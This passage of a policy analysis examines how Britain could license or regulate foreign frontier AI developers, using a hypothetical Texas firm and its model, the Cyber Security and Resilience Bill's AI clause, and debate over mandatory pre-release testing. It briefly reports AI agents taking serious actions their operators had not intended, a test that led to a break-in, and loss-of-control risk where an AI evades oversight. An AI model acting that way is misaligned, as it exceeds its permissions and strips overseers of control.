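A licence for supply would not directly control training or internal use abroad, so it would not have required permission for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The regulator could still influence how Bluestem worked in Texas by refusing to license Sorrel unless Bluestem showed that it had trained the model safely, and by making the licence conditional on Bluestem running its tests in isolation. Bluestem could refuse these terms and give up its British customers.

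### The AI clause of October 2026

The government has not proposed such a licence, but in October 2026 it tabled an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which already places security duties on data centres. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had told the Commons about several AI agents that took serious actions their operators had not intended. AISI itself reported one of these incidents, according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026).

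On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, against AI risks. These included loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also quotes Narayan's request to developers, which a permissioning regime would have made mandatory: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

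The government tabled the amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and that it would need secondary legislation and consultation with industry.

Critics think the clause goes much further. Writing for the website UnHerd, Smith argued that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models and penalise those that refused. She also objected that the government had introduced such a large power late, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. On her account, an AI developer would count as a "critical supplier" under the Bill if, for example, an energy company or a data centre used its model.

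The Bill does let regulators bring in important suppliers. One reason is an attack in June 2024 on a company that analysed medical samples for the NHS. It led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, a factsheet from June 2026. Under the Bill as introduced in 2025, a regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if it met these conditions:

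- It supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regime covers.
- It relies on computer networks or systems to supply them.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential or digital service, and the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in the UK.

None of these conditions depends on where the supplier is. If a British electricity company let Sorrel control some of its equipment, Bluestem could qualify while operating from Texas. Smith is therefore right that the regime could apply to foreign developers.

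But Bluestem would not qualify just by developing AI, or even by having British customers. If the electricity company used Sorrel only to write its staff newsletter, a failure would not threaten the electricity supply. Supplying the woman in Leeds would not count either, because she is not an organisation under the regime.

Supplying Tarn, the bank, would probably not bring Bluestem under the cyber rules, which cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services, but not banking. Financial services have their own scheme for critical suppliers, which the UK government cites as a comparison. A minister told MPs that "the scope of the Bill is tight" because the government had chosen to concentrate on essential services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*.

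Open-weight models are a harder case. Smith thinks a developer could come under the Bill if an essential service used a system built on its published model. But if the electricity company downloaded Sorrel 2 from a public website and ran it on its own machines, Bluestem would probably not be supplying the company directly, and a failure of Bluestem's computers would not affect the company's copy. Unless the new clause changes these conditions, the developer of an open-weight model would often not meet them.

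Smith's concern is more persuasive about what ministers could do later. The Bill lets them add sectors and security requirements through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than an Act. According to the factsheet, these powers take effect the day after the Bill becomes law. A future government might be able to cover many more uses of AI without another Act.

The rules on critical suppliers will take longer to start because they need secondary legislation, as do the rules on data centres, incident reporting and ministers' directions. Twelve regulators share the work, so if Bluestem sold Sorrel to an electricity company, a hospital and a water company, three regulators might each consider designating Bluestem as a critical supplier.

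The Bill, including its AI clause, was not law in early December 2026. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Peers had defeated the government in two October votes, on regular reviews of the legislation and on a register of hostile foreign powers, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). A Lords committee also complained in November that the Bill covered too few organisations, the opposite of Smith's worry.

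Even once in force, the critical supplier rules would not be a licence. Bluestem could sell Sorrel to the electricity company without anyone's permission, and a regulator would designate Bluestem afterwards if the service had come to depend on the model. The rules protect particular services that use AI, whereas a frontier licence would have to deal with dangers from the model wherever people in Britain used it.

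### Making a foreign developer obey

A fine is a serious threat to a developer with British staff, property or large British contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind is based there. But an American developer and its British subsidiary are legally separate, so a regulator could not automatically collect the parent's fine from the subsidiary. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom hold related companies jointly liable in some cases. An AI law could do the same, although a developer might respond by keeping very little money in its British company.

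A foreign company's local representative gives the regulator a contact in Britain, but the regulator may not be able to punish the representative for the company's breaches. UK data protection law requires many foreign companies to appoint one. In 2021 the High Court threw out a claim against an American company's British representative, ruling that representatives are not generally liable for breaches by the companies they represent.

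Parliament could also require a foreign developer to lodge a bond or hold insurance in Britain before it supplied a model, much as nuclear law requires a licensee to keep enough money available to meet claims up to the cap on its liability. The regulator could then collect a fine without going to a foreign court. A small developer might not be able to afford the bond, so the amount would have to depend on the size of its British business or the risk.

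**Duties on British customers.** Parliament could ban British organisations from using an unlicensed model. Tarn has a head office, a banking licence and millions of pounds that a court can seize, so it would probably obey the ban regardless of what Bluestem did. The offshore rules similarly rely on a duty holder with something valuable in British waters.

In August 2026 the government proposed a narrower version for the Cyber Bill, called vendor-related directions. These are modelled on the law it used to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from Britain's 5G networks. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that a minister could order a company to remove products it had already installed. The minister could keep the supplier's name secret and would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order.

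Ministers could also extend these directions to other organisations that carry out essential activities in the UK, so they might be able to include Tarn. They would still act one customer at a time and only for national security. Under a licence, by contrast, every covered customer would have to avoid Sorrel until the regulator had approved it.

The duty would work badly for private individuals. Parliament could make it an offence for the woman in Leeds to use an unlicensed chatbot, but the police could not practically enforce it, and few people would think she should be prosecuted. Much of the burden would also fall on British businesses, which would lose the use of a model their foreign competitors could still buy.

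If Bluestem refused to apply for a licence, a court could order internet providers to block Sorrel's website, app stores to remove the app, and payment companies to stop taking British subscriptions. These companies do a lot of business in Britain and would mostly comply. The regulator could also tell large cloud companies, which sell access to other developers' models, to stop offering Sorrel to British customers.

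The woman in Leeds could get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes her computer appear to be in another country. When sites began checking users' ages under the Online Safety Act in July 2025, Proton, which sells a VPN, said its hourly UK sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. Blocking would still stop most casual users, and a bank or hospital probably wouldn't rely on an illegal workaround. It would stop far fewer criminals, who have a stronger reason to get past it and are often abroad anyway.

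Blocking the model can also cause harm, since hospitals and security staff may depend on it. The regulator would have to decide quickly whether losing Sorrel was more dangerous than keeping it, and a developer that knew this might doubt that Britain would ever block it.

### After the weights are public

All of these methods work better while a developer keeps control of its model. A British law could treat publishing a model as supplying it to Britain, as the EU's Act does for its own market, and require Bluestem to get a licence before publishing Sorrel 2. Bluestem might apply, because it has an office in London and sells other services to British customers. A foreign developer with no British business would have little reason to.

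Bluestem could also exclude Britain by blocking downloads from British internet addresses. Someone in France could still download Sorrel 2 and post it on another site, where the student in Cardiff could get it. Bluestem would have obeyed the law, but the unlicensed model would still be in Britain.

Fining Bluestem after publication might discourage it from publishing Sorrel 3, but it would not remove Sorrel 2 from anyone's computer. A court could order internet providers to block the main websites that host the weights. British courts have used such orders against music and film piracy for more than a decade, and new copies of the blocked sites keep appearing. Once the student has the weights, she can run them without an internet connection, so blocking websites would not stop her from using the model.

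The duty on British customers would still have some effect. The regulator could forbid Tarn and the electricity company to use Sorrel 2 until someone had produced a safety case for their use of it. It could place the same duty on British data centres that rent out enough chips to run the model for many people, and on companies that build products with it. But the student and a careful criminal could keep running their own copies.

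## Is the legal difficulty the reason Britain has no frontier AI licence?

The legal difficulty is only part of the reason. Parliament could require a licence to supply a model in Britain, even if the developer trains it in Texas. When Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a new AI law in December 2026, he worried mainly that developers might keep their best models out of the country.

### From a promise to a refusal

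Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise covered developers, so it did not depend on finding a British site to license. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

No bill followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed one to stay in step with the Trump administration. By January 2026 the parliamentary session was nearly over, and a speaker in the Lords complained that the government had stalled, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The speaker thought the delay was also bad for business, because companies had to prepare for strict rules that might never come.

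In June another peer asked when ministers would start consulting on AI regulation, and whether they would regulate the development of models as well as their use. The peer blamed the lack of rules on American fear of falling behind China and British fear of holding back growth, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate.

Models kept improving in the meantime. In September Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons that the length of cyber task models could reliably finish in AISI's tests had been doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows more than fivefold in a year.

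In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech he gave on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not look to law alone. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws.

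His example is a better argument for a regulator than for the present arrangement. The inspectors of 1833 had a legal power to enter a mill without its owner's consent. AISI has over a hundred technical experts, but it can test a developer's unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The mills were also in Britain. Narayan accepted that no single country can deal with AI's challenges alone, partly because developers increasingly distribute capable models openly.

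A few days before the speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a committee of MPs four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published in a transcript:

- People should be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
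- Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham called these the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which he wants to continue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also said testing before release should become the norm. Reynolds gave his interview days later.

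### What Reynolds argued

On 6 December, Reynolds told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He warned that Britain could lose "access to the frontier models" as a result of taking a legal step (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules and no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

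Reynolds said that British legislation is limited in what it can do because most frontier development happens in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He also argued that Britain depends on the systems built there, so it should avoid making them harder to get.

These arguments are hard to reconcile. If a British law had nobody to regulate, no developer would withdraw a model because of it. Bluestem would withdraw Sorrel only if the law applied to supplying Sorrel in Britain and Bluestem disliked the terms. The worry about losing access therefore makes sense only if Parliament can find something for the law to attach to.

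Reynolds could still be right on both points if the main danger comes from training. A British law might then drive Sorrel out of Leeds without changing anything Bluestem does in Texas, so Britain would lose the model and be no safer. But if the danger comes from a British hospital or electricity company relying on Sorrel, rules about supply could reduce that danger.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and science committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as Constantin notes. He is right about the law, since Britain already does this for cars built in Japan and bets taken in Gibraltar. His reply answers the argument about reach, at least for models that a developer wants to sell in Britain, but it doesn't answer the argument about access, because a seller who dislikes the terms can leave the British market.

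Reynolds also said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Under this approach, financial regulators can ask Tarn how it uses Sorrel to answer customers, but they have much less say over how Bluestem trained Sorrel.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had criticised this approach in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators. It also thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often have less power to prevent harm. The committee was mostly concerned with problems such as discrimination and fake sexual images, but its point about liability also applies to Tarn and Bluestem.

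### Do developers hold models back?

Developers sometimes keep models out of countries with stricter rules. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, looked at 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

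GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Those shares equal about 41 and 26 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases must count a model twice if it was affected in both places. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Even if the other 12 were all British, regulation would still be the main cause of about half of the British cases.

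So Reynolds's worry has some basis, but the cases were not equally serious, and the percentage combines short delays with permanent absences. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' overall ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, although European developers could build products with it from the day of the American launch. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK, the highest rate of the four companies.

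Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market. Some new models went only to selected organisations, which the study did not count as a delay.

Britain had no frontier AI law during these years, so the 7% cannot measure the effect of one. The main regulatory cause of delay was data protection law, especially its rules about training on personal data, which existed long before chatbots. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study and were not yet enforceable.

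The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back more models from the EU. GovAI thinks this is probably because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, how a regulator behaves matters as well as whether a law exists. Under the same Act, a British regulator that published clear tests and answered quickly might cause far fewer delays than a slow one.

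Public sources don't always show why a launch was delayed, because a company that isn't ready may prefer to blame regulators. GovAI put nine cases down to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the views of John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study. He said European regulation, mainly data protection law, had sometimes led companies to delay or withhold models, and that policymakers should consider such delays when they design AI rules. This makes delay a drawback to weigh, but does not rule out a law.

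A licence could delay a model's release in Britain even if the developer were willing to sell it there. Suppose Parliament copied the offshore rule for new production platforms and required a safety case six months before launch. Bluestem would have to finish Sorrel 3 six months before its American launch or release it late in Britain, when the company might already be selling a better model elsewhere. This delay is a stronger argument for caution than the 7%, although Parliament could reduce it by setting the regulator a short deadline.

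The cost of a delay depends on what people use in the meantime. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI as a whole could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. If Sorrel 3 arrived ten weeks late, the loss would be much smaller, because Tarn would use the previous version for those ten weeks.

Britain can also lose access to frontier models without passing any law. American export controls have already made Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models for a time, and GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Even if Britain left frontier AI unregulated, the American government could still cut off Tarn's access.

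Some developers also seem to want more rules. Burnham said he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. Developers who want rules seem less likely to leave Britain over a modest law. But a developer may welcome global rules that bind its competitors and still object to a separate British licence.

### What the committee wants

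The committee that Byrne chairs published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, less than three weeks before Reynolds's interview. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs. It had started its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

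The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommends action on each. The powers needed to fill these gaps could attach to different things, and some would work better than others on a company that trains its models in Texas.

| Gap | What a new power could attach to | Would it work on Bluestem? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | No company directly, since these are standards for the other powers | Ministers could set them without Bluestem's help |
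| Access to models | The developer of any model supplied in Britain | Probably, while Bluestem wants British customers |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The developer and its claims | Probably, if Bluestem lets the checkers see enough |
| Internal use, training and containment | The training run and the developer's own systems | Only as a condition of supplying Sorrel in Britain |
| Safety evidence before release | The release of a model in Britain | Probably, while Bluestem wants British customers |
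| Incident reporting | The developer | Yes, but Bluestem might hide an incident in Texas |
| Power to stop a model | Supply in Britain, or a British data centre | Only for British users and computers |
| Irreversible release | The publication of weights | Only before publication, and only if Bluestem has something to lose in Britain |
| Liability and redress | The company responsible for harm in Britain | A court could award damages, but collecting them might be hard |
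| Protection for whistleblowers | The employment of the person who speaks up | Mostly for staff who work in Britain |

Only the fourth gap is mainly about what developers do during training and internal testing, the stages where the lack of a British site matters most. Parliament could address most of the others by placing duties on the developer or on supply.

Requiring safety evidence before release is the closest of these to a safety case. If Bluestem had to wait for a regulator to accept the evidence, the duty would amount to a licence for release. If it only had to submit the evidence, it could launch Sorrel the next day, and the regulator would have to review the evidence after release.

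The committee thinks no single approach is enough and suggests five that could work together. One is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which is closer to the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 than to a nuclear licence. The others are targeted laws for known risks, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The committee's economic argument is the reverse of Reynolds's. It believes that British businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This seems likely for a hospital choosing a system to help with diagnosis, but less obvious for someone who wants help with a letter and will probably use whichever chatbot is convenient. If the committee is right, better safeguards would increase adoption in Britain somewhat, even if a few models arrived late.

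### Could a regulator cost AISI its early access?

Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. This access is useful for testing, which showed, for example, that two OpenAI tools could beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

The fear makes sense if AISI itself becomes the regulator. At present Bluestem's engineers can show AISI an unfinished model, admit that a safeguard is weak and ask for help. If the same officials could refuse permission to release the model, Bluestem's lawyers might tell the engineers to hand over what the law required and say nothing more. A legal power can compel a developer to provide a model and documents, but it is a poor way to get engineers to speak frankly.

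Parliament could give the job of granting licences to an organisation other than AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body that works on testing methods and standards, and opposes turning it into a regulator.

Separation would help only if developers believed in it. If AISI passed every result to the regulator, Bluestem would have the same reason to hold back. If AISI kept its results secret, the regulator would have to repeat the tests or rely on outside evaluators, and might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. Parliament could let AISI keep ordinary results confidential but require it to report an immediate threat to life. Some developers would still be nervous, but the exception would be narrow enough for them to understand.

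Protecting voluntary access also has a drawback. The committee notes that goodwill does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents, or act when a public body disagrees with them about safety. Suppose AISI found that Sorrel could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, and Bluestem thought the test was unrealistic. AISI could try to persuade Bluestem, but it could not delay the launch.

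Independent checking is also limited when the developer controls what outsiders may publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Britain would lose something valuable if developers stopped cooperating with AISI, but developers can already restrict its access whenever they like.

### The site, the suppliers and the choice

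The lack of a site explains why Parliament cannot simply copy nuclear law and why a British regulator could do little about a training run in Texas, but not why Britain has no binding frontier rules at all. Labour promised rules for companies in 2024, when most large training sites were already abroad. The EU, in much the same position, has passed binding rules that cover foreign developers. In October 2026, the British government proposed powers over foreign AI suppliers to essential services, which suggests it does not think distance makes such powers impossible.

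The legal difficulty matters in a more indirect way. A licence that cannot control training brings fewer benefits, so ministers have less reason to risk annoying developers. Reynolds exaggerates this weakness when he complains of rules with no one to regulate, but the weakness is real.

Dependence on foreign suppliers explains more of the government's caution than the legal difficulty does. Britain has strong AI research and cybersecurity institutions but little frontier development of its own, as the University of Surrey notes. It also has roughly 70 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, so a developer would give up a smaller market by leaving. British ministers therefore have good reason to worry about demanding more than the EU does. They have much less reason to worry about a duty that developers already meet elsewhere, or one that costs little to meet, such as reporting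 serious incidents. Dependence therefore better explains why Britain has no strict licence than why it has no frontier AI law.

The rest of the reason is political. Ministers could accept a small risk of late releases in return for some control over the models sold in Britain, but so far they have decided not to. That may be reasonable, especially while Burnham is seeking an international agreement, but it is a choice about how much risk to take with safety and how much with growth. If Bluestem moved all its training to Slough, ministers would have a site to license, but they would probably still worry that a licence would make the company leave.
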